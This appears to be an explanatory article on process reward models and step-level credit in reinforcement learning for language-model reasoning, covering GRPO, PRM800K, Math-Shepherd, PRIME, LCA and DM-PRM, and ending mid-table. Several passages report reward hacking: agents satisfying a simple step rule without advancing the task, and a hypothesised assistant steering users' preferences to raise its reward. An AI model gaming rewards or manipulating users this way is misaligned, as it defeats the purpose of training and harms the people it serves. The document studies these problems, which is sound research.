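# Process reward models and step-level credit in reinforcement learning for language-model reasoning

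## What problem do rewards for intermediate steps solve?

A process reward model (PRM) is a machine-learning model that scores the individual steps of a worked solution, such as the lines of a calculation. Developers of language models use PRMs to pick the best of several finished solutions and to supply rewards during reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and error to work through problems in mathematics and programming. Much of this training uses no PRM. A program compares the final answer with a known one, and the reward depends only on the result.

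### From a sampled solution to an update

A language model writes a solution one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. For each token, the model assigns a probability to every possible choice, given the problem and the text so far. A sampling program draws one at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats the process until the solution ends. Because the draws are random, the same model produces different solutions to the same problem.

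In reinforcement learning terms, the model is the policy, the text so far is the state and the next token is the action, as Zhang (2026) explains in the survey *From Reasoning to Agentic*. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) instead treated a whole line of reasoning as a single action in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*.

An outcome reward is a single number that a grader gives to a complete solution, usually 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it is not. *DAPO* (2025) describes an open training system from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong that uses −1 instead of 0. The system's developers avoided learned reward models because of reward hacking, in which training raises the measured reward without improving what the reward was meant to measure. They also rewrote problems so that every answer is an integer, which a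 program can check without errors in parsing formulas.

A policy gradient method turns the reward into a change in the model's parameters. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter of an online textbook, writes the update as a product of two factors. One is the direction in parameter space that makes the sampled action more likely, and the other is a number for how good the action was. A positive number makes the action more likely in future and a negative number makes it less likely. The basic version is REINFORCE, from Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*. For a language model it reads

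$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\,(R - b)\sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the problem, $y_t$ is the $t$-th token of a $T$-token solution, and $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the policy with parameters $\theta$ gives to that token. $R$ is the outcome reward, $\alpha$ sets the size of the update, and $b$ is a baseline. The sum appears because the probability of a solution is the product of its token probabilities, and the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms.

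Williams proved that the average of this update over many samples follows the gradient of the expected reward. The gradient of $\log \pi(y)$ equals $\nabla\pi(y)/\pi(y)$, and the model samples a solution $y$ with probability $\pi(y)$, so the two factors of $\pi(y)$ cancel in the average. This leaves the sum of $R(y)\nabla\pi(y)$ over all possible solutions, which is the gradient of the expected reward.

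The baseline $b$ is a reference level for the reward. Without one, rewards of 1 and 0 would make correct solutions more likely and produce no update for wrong ones. With $b$ at 0.5, the update also makes wrong solutions less likely. Any baseline that does not depend on the sampled solution leaves the average update unchanged, because the probabilities of all solutions add up to 1, a constant whose gradient is zero. The baseline does change the variance of the updates. Williams had no rule for choosing $b$, but cited simulations in which a running estimate of past rewards did better than the alternatives tried.

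*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) introduced proximal policy optimization (PPO), which clips its objective to remove the incentive to move the policy far from the one that produced the samples. PPO takes its baseline from a critic, a second network trained to predict, from each point in the text, how much reward the policy will still collect.

For language models the critic is a burden. It is typically about as large as the policy, and since only the last token usually carries a reward, it is hard to train a critic that is accurate at every token. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) gives both reasons for dropping it in favour of group relative policy optimization (GRPO). GRPO samples a group of $G$ solutions to the same problem and uses the group's mean reward as the baseline. The advantage of solution $i$, meaning how much better it did than the policy's average, is

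$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{\sigma_R}$$

Here $R_i$ is the reward of solution $i$, $\bar{R}$ is the group's mean reward and $\sigma_R$ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Every token of solution $i$ receives this value. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the scale of the rewards irrelevant, so rewards of 1 and −1 give the same advantages as 1 and 0. The full method also uses PPO-style clipping and penalizes drift from a reference model.

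The group mean can be a good substitute for a critic. Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization*, proved that as groups grow, GRPO becomes equivalent to an algorithm with access to the policy's true value function. But the mean is only one number per problem, while a critic makes a prediction at every token. If the critic is accurate, a sudden drop in its predictions between two lines can point to the line with the error. GRPO lacks this information because it removes the critic.

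### Credit within a solution

Suppose a bakery bakes 64 loaves and sells 16 of them before noon, and the policy has to calculate the percentage sold. The policy samples four solutions of three steps each.

| Solution | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Outcome reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The share sold is 16/64 | Divide both numbers by 16: 1/4 | 1/4 is 25% | 1 | +1 |
| B | The share sold is 16/64 | Strike out the 6 in both numbers: 1/4 (wrong) | 1/4 is 25% | 1 | +1 |
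| C | The share sold is 16/64 | Divide both numbers by 16: 1/4 | 1/4 is 40% (wrong) | 0 | −1 |
| D | Add the loaves sold to the loaves baked: 16/80 (wrong) | Divide both numbers by 16: 1/5 | 1/5 is 20% | 0 | −1 |

The mean reward is 0.5. Each reward differs from it by 0.5, so the standard deviation is also 0.5 and the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1.

Every token of C gets the same −1 as every token of D, even though C was right until its last line and D was wrong from its first. B reached the correct answer by an invalid method, striking out a shared digit. This happens to work for 16/64, but for 15/54 it gives 1/4 instead of 5/18. The update still gives that line the same reward as the sound division in A.

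Adding up the credit for each line across the group shows the damage more clearly. (This assumes that shared lines have identical wording and that all four solutions are equally long, since the original GRPO objective gives tokens in longer solutions less weight.) The correct first line appears in A, B and C and collects +1, +1 and −1, for a net of +1, while D's faulty first line collects −1, as it should. After the correct first line, dividing by 16 appears in A and C and collects +1 and −1, for a net of zero, while striking out the sixes collects +1. These two second lines are alternative continuations of the same text and draw on the same total probability, so the update tends to favour the fallacy over the sound method.

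With thousands of samples instead of four, much of this would average out. The slip in C's last line would presumably follow the fallacy about as often as it follows the division, so the two versions of the second line would get about the same credit. In practice, the theorem in Williams means that single updates are noisy but their average is right, though only about the reward. No number of samples on this problem would give the fallacy less credit than the division, because both lead to 25 equally often. Only problems on which the fallacy fails could do that.

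An outcome reward can give a step the wrong credit for two reasons. The step may have happened to appear alongside good or bad steps in the few solutions sampled, an error that more samples would correct. Or the step may be wrong in a way that does not affect the answer, in which case more samples of the same problem would not help.

The noise matters more as solutions get longer. Zhang estimates that a solution takes about 500 tokens for a grade-school problem and 10,000 to more than 30,000 for a hard competition problem. A right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit of information, and GRPO applies the resulting advantage equally to every token. Agent tasks, in which a model calls tools and reads the results over many turns, routinely reach 100,000 to 500,000 tokens, according to Zhang. If the agent makes a wrong call at turn 3 and the task fails, dozens of sensible later actions receive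 the same penalty as the mistake. Williams had already found REINFORCE especially slow when the only reward comes at the end of an episode, which was unsurprising because it works by "spreading credit or blame uniformly over all past times".

Solutions like B occur in practice. Uesato and colleagues trained a model with 70 billion parameters on grade-school word problems by repeatedly sampling solutions and fine-tuning on those whose final answer was right. People then checked the reasoning in solutions with correct answers. When the team chose each answer by majority vote among 96 samples, 19.8% of the correct answers came with at least one wrong step. The figure was 12.1% for a model that had first learned from human-written solutions. These estimates are rough. The 19.8% falls to 7.9% if both raters must agree on the error and rises to 31.7% if one is enough. They also concern easy problems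 and a model from 2022, so the rate for current models may be quite different. But grading by final answer still marks a solution correct whatever its reasoning, and *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) reports the same false positives on harder competition mathematics.

### No signal when all solutions score alike

Now suppose the policy samples another group for the bakery problem and gets two solutions like C and two like D. All four rewards are 0, so each equals the mean and every advantage is 0. (Programmers usually add a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero.) The group contributes nothing to the update, apart from any drift penalty the developer has included. The policy therefore learns nothing from the fact that two of the solutions were one line away from the correct answer, while two were based on a misreading of the problem.

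A group of two solutions like A and two like B has the same problem. All four solutions get a reward of 1, so their advantages are all zero and training does not correct the fallacy in B.

*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) gives the general rule. If $k$ of $G$ solutions are correct, each correct one has an advantage of $(G-k)/(G\sigma)$ and each wrong one has $-k/(G\sigma)$, where $\sigma = \sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Averaged over the group, the update is $\sigma$ times the difference between the average gradient of the correct solutions and that of the wrong ones. With eight solutions, $\sigma$ is 0.5 when four are correct, about 0.33 when one is correct, and zero when all or none are correct.

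How often a group's solutions all fail or all succeed depends on how hard the problem is for the policy. If the policy solves a problem with probability $p$, all $G$ solutions in the group fail with probability $(1-p)^G$. For a problem that the policy solves 1% of the time, this probability is about 85% with the 16 solutions per problem used in *DAPO* and about 53% with the 64 used in *DeepSeekMath*. Groups of all successes are equally likely for a problem that the policy solves 99% of the time. Uniform groups are therefore common early in training, on very hard tasks, and once the policy has mastered its problems, which matches the account in *EP-GRPO* (2026).

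*DAPO* deals with this by dropping every problem whose samples are all right or all wrong, then sampling more until the batch is full. In a run without this filter, the share of problems on which every sample was correct kept growing, so fewer problems in each batch contributed to learning. The filter was the last in a series of changes to GRPO, and adding it raised the trained model's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, from 42 to 50. This was the largest gain in the series, but the filter was tested only on top of the other changes and might have given a different gain alone.

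Filtering saves computation but does not make hard problems more informative. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) points out that filtering nearly always discards the hardest problems when the group size is fixed, so training favors problems of middling difficulty. It varies the number of samples per problem to give hard problems a better chance of producing a success. This works when successes are rare but possible, although at a success rate of one in a thousand, the policy needs a thousand attempts on average to find one. A problem that the policy never solves gives no training signal at any group size.

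Some evidence suggests that the groups that hold training back are those in which every sample fails. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) tracked two variants of GRPO, one stronger than the other, and recorded at each checkpoint the share of problems on which every sample failed. That share had a strong negative correlation with relative performance (r = −0.86). The correlation is consistent with missing updates holding training back, but it would also appear if they did not, because a weaker model fails more problems outright whatever the reason for its weakness.

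### Rewards for steps

The bakery groups show two separate problems. First, a single score for a whole solution cannot show which steps helped and which did harm. Second, there is no signal when all samples score alike. Either problem can occur without the other. The group of A, B, C and D had the strongest signal a right-or-wrong reward can give, but credit still went to the wrong place. The group in which every sample failed had no signal. Drawing more samples can provide a signal on a hard problem, but B's fallacy would still be rewarded.

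The credit assignment problem is much older than language models. Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trace it to Marvin Minsky, who observed in 1961 that each success of a learning machine rests on a vast number of internal decisions and asked how to divide the credit among them. Pignatelli and colleagues describe the problem as learning, from limited experience, how much an action influenced an outcome. One of the main difficulties they identify is telling outcomes due to luck from outcomes due to good decisions, and B is a lucky outcome in this sense. Work on language models has revived interest in the problem, and Zhang counts 56 methods for assigning credit in language-model training from January 2024 to July 2026.

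One response is to reward the steps themselves. A process reward is a score for an intermediate step of a solution. *VeriGate* (2026) writes an outcome reward as a function $R_{\text{out}}(x, y)$ of the problem and the whole solution, and a process reward as a function $r_{\text{proc}}(x, y_{<t}, y_t)$ of the problem, the solution so far and the next step. A PRM is a model that computes such a process reward. Lightman and colleagues, for example, trained a PRM on steps labelled by people to predict, after the last token of each step, whether that step is correct. Labels can also come from other sources.

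Lightman and colleagues explain that outcome and process supervision both reveal that a wrong solution contains a mistake, but only process supervision reveals where. An accurate PRM would mark the third line of C and the first line of D. It would also mark the second line of B, which no check of the final answer can do. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) likens this to a teacher pointing to line 3 of a student's work as the place where the logic went wrong.

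Step scores can also help when every solution in a group gets the same outcome reward. In a group of two solutions like C and two like D, all four have an outcome reward of 0, but the first lines of C and D deserve different scores, so a training method that uses step scores can still compare the solutions.

The textbook goes too far in presenting process supervision as the solution to the credit assignment problem. A correctness label does not measure how much a step helped. A step can be true and contribute nothing, as when a solver restates the question or proves a fact that the rest of the solution never uses.

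Using a PRM also makes the reward less reliable. *VeriGate* describes outcome rewards as sparse but reliable and hard to exploit, provided the checker is trustworthy. It describes PRMs as open to bias, miscalibration and reward hacking because they are learned models. A program that compares 40 with 25 will reject C every time, but a PRM that has seen many fractions correctly reduced to 1/4 may well accept the step that strikes out the sixes.

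## Who or what labels the steps?

Whether a PRM would catch the struck-out sixes in solution B depends mainly on where its training labels came from. The first PRMs learned from labels written by people who read solutions line by line. This is slow and expensive, so most later methods get their step scores from extra samples of the policy, from final answers alone or from another language model.

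### Human labels

In 2022, Uesato and colleagues asked people to find the first major mistake in model-written solutions to grade-school word problems. A step counted as a major mistake if it stated something false, or if the solver would have to undo it to reach the correct solution. Each annotator saw the problem, a reference solution and the model's solution. All steps before the mistake were labeled "correct", and the mistake and all later steps "incorrect". The team discarded about a fifth of the data, because some annotators disagreed with others too often or had flagged a problem as ambiguous. This left 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions.

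The PRM was a language model that learned to write "correct" or "incorrect" after each step. For comparison, the team trained an outcome reward model (ORM) to make the same kind of prediction, but gave every step of a solution the same label, based only on whether the final answer was right.

The PRM and the ORM were each used to pick an answer from 96 sampled solutions and to guide reinforcement learning. With the PRM, the training program sampled 96 candidates for each next step, kept the one with the highest score and fine-tuned the policy on the resulting solutions. With the ORM, it ranked whole solutions instead. Neither procedure is a policy gradient method, because each only trains the policy to reproduce selected text.

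| What the policy learned from | How the answer was picked | Wrong final answers | Correct answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own solutions with correct answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Its own solutions with correct answers | ORM | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human-written solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Human-written solutions | ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human-written solutions | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% |
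| Human-written solutions, then training with the ORM | ORM | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Human-written solutions, then training with the PRM | PRM | 12.9% | 3.8% |

With majority voting, training on final answers produced nearly as many correct answers as training on human solutions, but far more of those correct answers came from faulty reasoning. Human step labels helped surprisingly little. The PRM, which was trained on those labels, led to slightly more correct answers than the ORM when the two were used only to choose among answers, and slightly fewer after reinforcement learning. The reasoning-error rates are too noisy to show which was better at reducing bad reasoning.

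The ORM did so well because it had learned to judge steps. Its predictions agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but with the final-answer labels it had trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that models find it easier to recognize a sound step than to work out the answer. They warn that this may not hold outside mathematics, where bad reasoning can be more useful for getting a good result. The comparison was also imperfect because the PRM had already learned from final answers. The team had so few human labels that they started it from the ORM's parameters.

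Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI returned to the question in 2023 with harder problems, a stronger model and about eighty times as many labels. A version of GPT-4 wrote solutions to competition problems from the MATH dataset, one step per line. Annotators labelled the steps positive, negative or neutral, and in the main phase stopped at the first negative one. They knew the correct final answer but had no reference solution; seeing one might have biased them toward one method. The published dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 usable labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

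PRM800K's labelling instructions define a neutral step as correct, reasonable and easy to verify, and a positive step as one that also makes progress toward the solution. The labels therefore partly distinguish steps that are only correct from steps that are also useful. The scoring rule counted neutral steps as positive, which discarded this distinction. This made little difference when picking solutions, since four ways of combining step scores into a solution score gave results between 77.4% and 78.2%.

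Most solutions contain either no mistake or an obvious one, and labels on those do little to improve a PRM. The team therefore showed annotators mainly "convincing wrong-answer solutions", which the current PRM rated highly although the final answer was wrong. The PRM must have scored at least one step wrongly in each of these. The team repeated this over ten rounds, retraining the PRM after each. In a smaller simulation, choosing solutions in roughly this way was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as choosing them at random. Annotators had to match the researchers' labels on at least 75% of 30 test questions to start, and the team kept checking them with hidden questions.

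The PRM learned by maximizing the log-likelihood of the human label after each step. It scored a solution by multiplying the probabilities that each step was correct. Its top-scoring solution out of 1,860 was correct for 78.2% of 500 held-out problems. An ORM did only slightly better than a majority vote. On 234 recent exam questions in physics, chemistry, calculus and competition mathematics, with 100 solutions per question, the PRM reached 72.9%, the ORM 63.8% and the majority vote 61.3%.

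The two reward models had trained on different solutions, so the gap could have come from the data. To test this, Lightman and colleagues used the large PRM to label training data for smaller reward models, which all trained on the same solutions. The models trained on step labels still clearly outperformed those trained on outcome labels at every dataset size. Lightman and colleagues think Uesato and colleagues found no such gap because they had few step labels, which fits the trend in these experiments.

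Lightman and colleagues also argued that process supervision is safer than outcome supervision. An outcome reward treats the final answer as a proxy for good behavior, and a model may learn to exploit the proxy. Process supervision directly rewards reasoning that people endorse, so it should produce reasoning that people can follow. Safer methods often perform worse, but in their experiments process supervision outperformed outcome supervision.

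The experiments support only the claim about performance. Lightman and colleagues never used the PRM's scores to train the model that wrote the solutions, so they could not see how such training affects its reasoning. Uesato and colleagues did train a policy this way, but training with the ORM left about as few reasoning errors as training with the PRM. They also point out that written reasoning need not match what happens inside the network.

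Uesato and colleagues offer a second argument, about an assistant that deals with the same user many times. If the reward is the user's overall satisfaction, the assistant can gain by steering the user toward preferences that are easy to satisfy. If people score each action by itself, an earlier action gets no credit for changing the user's preferences. This works only if the labels don't depend on an action's consequences, and many of the cheaper substitutes for human labels do.

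### Sampled continuations

Math-Shepherd, a method that Wang and colleagues introduced in 2023, labels a step by trying to finish the solution from there. A program cuts the solution after step $t$, lets a language model write $N$ different continuations and compares each final answer with the known one. The hard label is 1 if at least one continuation is correct and 0 otherwise. The soft label is the share of continuations that are correct. A PRM then learns to predict the labels by minimizing the cross-entropy

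$$L = -\sum_{t}\big[\,y_t \log p_t + (1-y_t)\log(1-p_t)\,\big]$$

where $y_t$ is the label of step $t$ and $p_t$ is the PRM's score for it.

If the bakery problem is run with eight continuations per step and seven of them reach 25% from the sound second line of C, that line gets a hard label of 1 and a soft label of 0.875. If only one continuation from D's faulty first line corrects the mistake by starting again and reaches 25%, the faulty line gets a soft label of only 0.125, but its hard label is 1, the same as the sound step's. The fallacy in B should get about the same labels as the sound division, since both lead to 1/4. Both kinds of label measure the chance of success from a given point, not whether the step is correct.

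No person has to read the solutions, but the sampling takes a lot of computation. For a solution of ten equally long steps, sampling eight continuations after each of the first nine steps generates as much text as 36 complete solutions. In *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025) say the method needs about ten times more samples for each step than sampling whole solutions does, which they consider too many to repeat throughout reinforcement learning. Later variants of the method try to use the samples more efficiently. OmegaPRM uses a tree search to decide which solutions to sample, and SCAN uses the sampling model's confidence to clean the labels.

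A PRM trained on such labels can be useful for choosing solutions but poor at finding errors. In *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained a PRM from a 7-billion-parameter model using Math-Shepherd labels. They tested it on ProcessBench, where the task is to identify the first wrong step in a solution or judge that there is none. The PRM's average F1 score was 27.8 out of 100, where F1 is the harmonic mean of the accuracy on flawed and on flawless solutions.

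The same PRM also selected one of 64 solutions to each MATH problem. For a weak Mistral-family model, it raised accuracy to 33.2%, compared with 22.8% for majority vote. For a stronger Qwen model, its accuracy was 69.6%, one percentage point below majority vote.

### Learning step scores from final answers

Since the ORM of Uesato and colleagues had learned to judge steps without any step labels, a method might do this on purpose. PRIME, the method of Cui and colleagues, gets a reward for every token from a model that trains only on outcomes. It uses two language models. One is the reward model $\pi_\phi$, and the other is a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, by default a frozen copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning. The reward of a whole solution is

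$$r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

with $\beta = 0.05$. It is positive if the reward model finds the solution more likely than the reference model does. The logistic function $\sigma$ turns this reward into a predicted probability that the answer is correct, and training minimizes the cross-entropy with the outcome reward $R$:

$$L = -\big[R \log \sigma(r(y)) + (1-R)\log(1-\sigma(r(y)))\big]$$

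As in the policy gradient, the logarithm splits into a sum with one term per token:

$$r(y) = \sum_{t} r_t, \qquad r_t = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

PRIME uses $r_t$ as the process reward for token $t$. To see what it measures, take a partial solution and average the ratio $\pi_\phi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ over all the ways the reference model might finish it. The reference model's probability for each continuation cancels, and the reward model's probabilities for the continuations add up to 1. Only the ratio for the partial solution remains, and therefore

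$$\sum_{s \le t} r_s = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x,\, y_{\le t})}\big[e^{\,r(y)/\beta}\big]$$

The running total after token $t$ is thus a weighted average of the final reward over the reference model's possible continuations, with much more weight on those that score well. Each token's reward is the change in this average. PRIME in effect estimates the same thing that Math-Shepherd estimates by sampling continuations, but without generating any.

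However, this identity holds for any two language models, including untrained ones, so the token rewards carry useful information only if $r(y)$ has learned to predict correct answers. The loss also does not identify which token mattered, because its derivative with respect to $r_t$ is the same for every token of the solution, $\sigma(r(y)) - R$. The reward model has to find the important steps by comparing many solutions, and a fallacy that reliably gives the right answer, such as B's, will look like a good step.

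PRIME gets its labels with almost no extra work. In each round, the policy generates four solutions to each of 256 problems, and a program grades the final answers (for code, the grade is the share of tests passed). PRIME drops problems that were too easy or too hard, scores the tokens of the remaining solutions, and trains the reward model on the same grades. The policy then learns from the sum of two advantages, one from the token rewards and one from the outcome. At the start, the reward model and the reference model are identical, so every token reward is zero.

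Cui and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model this way. After 240 steps, it averaged 41.0% on seven mathematics and programming benchmarks, compared with 36.9% after the same training with outcome rewards alone and 28.8% before reinforcement learning. It matched the training reward of the outcome-only run in 40% of the steps, which the paper reports as 2.5 times the sample efficiency. However, each PRIME step involves more computation because it also runs and trains the second language model. The headline average of 43.9% comes from 592 steps of PRIME, while the outcome-only run stopped at 240.

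The experiments also show why the reward model has to keep learning. When Cui and colleagues trained a reward model in advance and then froze it, it was accurate at first at telling correct solutions from wrong ones, but got steadily worse as the policy changed. Reward models that kept training on the policy's new solutions improved. Training the reward model in advance on 500,000 extra examples worked worse than starting from a copy of the initial policy. The team guesses that the extra examples, which came from other models, did not resemble what the policy writes.

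Jia and colleagues object that methods like PRIME treat all steps alike when they learn from an outcome. Their method, LCA, assumes that a solution is correct exactly when every step is correct. The PRM estimates the probability $p_t$ that each partial solution already contains an error. Only the final answer is labeled, so LCA has to combine the $p_t$ into one prediction for the whole solution.

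The obvious way to do this is to take the largest $p_t$, but this failed in preliminary tests. The last "partial" solution is the complete one, so the PRM could predict the outcome from it alone, and it soon gave the same trivial value everywhere else. LCA uses a weighted average in which suspicious steps count for more:

$$\hat{p} = \sum_{t} w_t\, p_t, \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{p_t/\alpha}}{\sum_j e^{p_j/\alpha}}$$

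The training loss is the cross-entropy between $\hat{p}$ and the outcome. Suppose the PRM gives the three lines of solution C error probabilities of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9. With $\alpha = 0.1$, almost all the weight falls on the last line and $\hat{p}$ is 0.90. With $\alpha = 1$, $\hat{p}$ is 0.52, closer to the plain average of 0.37 than to the maximum of 0.9.

This matters because the theory and the main experiments use different values of $\alpha$. Jia and colleagues prove that only the true step labels minimize the expected loss, provided that $\alpha$ is small enough, correct partial solutions appear often enough in correct solutions, and correct final answers imply correct reasoning. The main experiments use $\alpha = 1$. Since every $p_t$ lies between 0 and 1, the most suspicious step can weigh at most $e \approx 2.7$ times as much as the least suspicious one, which is a rather soft version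 of the weakest link. The team chose this value by trying twenty settings on one of the four parts of ProcessBench, so step labels did play a small role.

Even so, LCA found errors better on average than the other methods compared, which all trained on the same dataset. On the 7-billion-parameter model it scored 40.2 on ProcessBench, against 38.1 for the runner-up and 32.5 for an implicit PRM of the kind used in PRIME. On a 3-billion-parameter model the lead was larger, 37.6 against 30.9. The lead on the larger model came from the easier problems, and on the hardest part of the benchmark LCA scored lower than the implicit PRM, 19.9 against 25.1.

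In a separate test, LCA almost matched a PRM trained on PRM800K's step labels. For this test, Jia and colleagues derived the label for each whole solution from the human step labels, so a solution that reached the right answer through faulty reasoning counted as wrong. They list as a limitation that ordinary final-answer grading marks such solutions correct. They have not yet used LCA in reinforcement learning.

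### Asking another model

A general language model can judge steps without special training. A developer gives it the problem and the solution and asks for the first wrong step. A generative PRM is trained for this job. It writes a critique of a step and then a verdict, and the probability of the verdict serves as the score. Writing the critique lets the model redo a calculation before giving a verdict, but generating it token by token makes scoring slower than with a PRM like that of Lightman and colleagues, which scores all steps in one pass over the solution.

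The quality of a prompted judge depends heavily on the model. In the ProcessBench results that Jia and colleagues collected, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 5.1 and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 32.6, slightly above a published Math-Shepherd PRM at 31.5. These are small models from 2024, so the figures are weak evidence about the best current judges.

Strong judges are expensive to run on every step of every sample. In *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models*, Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that asking Claude Sonnet 5 for the first error in solutions and agent logs from four benchmarks cost between $10.70 and $27.20 per 1,000 items and typically took 7 to 10 seconds per item. Their alternative cost between $0.06 and $0.73 per 1,000 items and took about 0.3 seconds per item. This comparison does not cover accuracy.

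The alternative, DM-PRM, uses a decision model, which answers yes-or-no questions with a probability instead of text. Fan and colleagues used a commercial one, Jev 1.13, without further training, and applied it to agents in two simulated environments. In ALFWorld, the agent uses text commands to do household tasks, such as heating a cup and putting it in a cabinet. In WebShop, it has to find and buy a product that fits a description.

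After each episode, the decision model receives the task, the log of actions and observations, and a note on whether the agent succeeded. For every step it then answers a question that begins, in the ALFWorld version, by asking whether the step made "progress toward completing the task". DM-PRM turns the resulting probability $p_{i,k}$ for step $k$ of episode $i$ into a credit and adds it to the advantage from GRPO or a similar method:

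$$A_{i,k} = A_i^{\text{GRPO}} + w\,\frac{p_{i,k} - \mu}{\max(\sigma,\,0.1)}$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores over all steps in the group, and $w$ sets the weight of the credit. The lower limit of 0.1 keeps tiny differences between scores from turning into large credits.

The credit exists even when every episode in a group fails, as happened in 9 of 16 groups in the first round on ALFWorld and 14 of 16 on WebShop. The decision model also separated useful from useless steps well in a test before training. Picking up an object named in the task scored 0.92 on average, and picking up any other object scored 0.07.

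With a 1.5-billion-parameter policy, adding the credit to GRPO raised success on ALFWorld from 66.3% to 90.0%, and from 63.7% to 92.9% in rooms the agent had not trained in. On WebShop, success rose from 59.1% to 72.2%. Adding the credit to GiGPO, which already compares steps taken from the same state, produced smaller gains of 4.9 points on ALFWorld and 3.5 on WebShop. These WebShop figures come from the benchmark's usual split, in which most test goals also occur in training. With new goals, success rose from 69.2% to 77.0%, in one run of each method.

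A simple rule could not replace the decision model. Fan and colleagues gave a score of 1 to every valid action that had an effect and did not repeat an earlier one. The agent learned to look around and check its inventory, which satisfied the rule but did not advance the task. After 60 rounds it solved 11.4% of the ALFWorld tasks, compared with 37.1% with plain GRPO and 72.1% with the decision model.

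Good scores can still train the wrong behavior, as happened in WebShop. An untrained agent mostly buys the wrong product, so its purchases get low scores, while its searches look reasonable and get high ones. When each step's score was compared with the scores of all other steps, the agent learned to search more and buy less. In a pilot run, purchases fell from 39 to 23 out of 128 episodes within three rounds. Comparing purchases only with purchases and searches only with searches fixed this.

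"Zero-shot" also needs some qualification, because people still had to tell the decision model what a good step is. The ALFWorld question includes a description of useful progress, such as going to a place the agent has not searched yet. For WebShop, Fan and colleagues chose among four wordings using scripted episodes in which they knew which steps were right. This takes far less work than labelling 75,000 solutions. The team trained only agents, so the gains may not carry over to mathematical reasoning, where a bad step can be much harder to spot than a wasted click.

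### Costs and typical errors

| Labeller | What it needs | Cost per step | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (Uesato and colleagues; Lightman and colleagues) | Trained annotators, instructions and quality checks | Human reading time, up to the first mistake | Missed subtle mistakes; disagreement on ambiguous steps |
| Sampled continuations (Math-Shepherd) | Known final answers and a model to finish the solutions | Several continuations, about ten times the usual sampling | Accepts wrong steps that still lead to the right answer; rejects sound steps if the model cannot finish the problem |
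| Implicit reward (PRIME) | Known final answers and a second language model that keeps training | No extra samples; one pass over the solution, plus training | Rewards whatever tends to appear in solutions with correct answers |
| Weakest step (LCA) | Solutions with known final answers | No extra samples; one pass over the solution | Flags sound steps in wrong solutions; learns to accept lucky mistakes |
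| Prompted judge | A strong language model and a prompt | About 1 to 3 cents per solution or agent log for Claude Sonnet 5 | Varies widely; small models miss many mistakes |
| Decision model (DM-PRM) | Access to the model and a question for each environment | About 4 cents per 1,000 steps | Can favor a whole kind of action, such as searching over buying |

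## Should a step be scored for correctness, chance of success or progress?

The labelling methods differ in what they measure as well as in cost. Human annotators judge whether a step is correct, Math-Shepherd estimates the chance of success from that step, and DM-PRM scores progress toward a goal. A model trained on any of these labels is called a PRM, and the meanings are often confused. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for instance, defines a PRM as a model that estimates whether a step is "useful or correct", though a step can easily be one without the other.

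### Three scores for one step

Correctness depends only on the text. Jia and colleagues call a step wrong if its conclusion is false or does not follow from what came before. Steps after a wrong one build on its mistake, so it is unclear what it would mean for one of them to be right by itself. They therefore label the whole partial solution up to each step, and once it contains an error, they count every longer version as wrong too.

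The prefix value is the probability that the policy reaches a correct final answer from a given partial solution. It depends on which model continues the solution, so the same partial solution may have a prefix value of 0.9 for a strong model and 0.1 for a weak one. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, reserve the term PRM for models that judge the current step and use "value model" for those that predict future success. By their definitions, training a PRM on Math-Shepherd labels makes it partly a value model.

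Progress is the change in prefix value that a step causes. The table below compares the three scores on steps from the bakery problem and from a second problem, which asks the solver to find the remainder when $3^{100}$ is divided by 7 without using a calculator. The values are invented, but 0.125 and 0.875 match the soft labels in the earlier Math-Shepherd example.

| Step | Correct? | Prefix value before | Prefix value after | Progress |
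|---|---|---|---|---|
| "We need the percentage of the 64 loaves that were sold" | Yes | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| "Add the loaves sold to the loaves baked: 16/80" | No | 0.5 | 0.125 | −0.375 |
| "Wait, the 16 loaves are among the 64, so the share is 16/64" | True, but follows an error | 0.125 | 0.75 | +0.625 |
| "Strike out the 6 in both numbers: 1/4" | No | 0.75 | 0.875 | +0.125 |
| "Write out $3^{100}$ in full and divide it by 7" | Yes | 0.6 | 0.05 | −0.55 |

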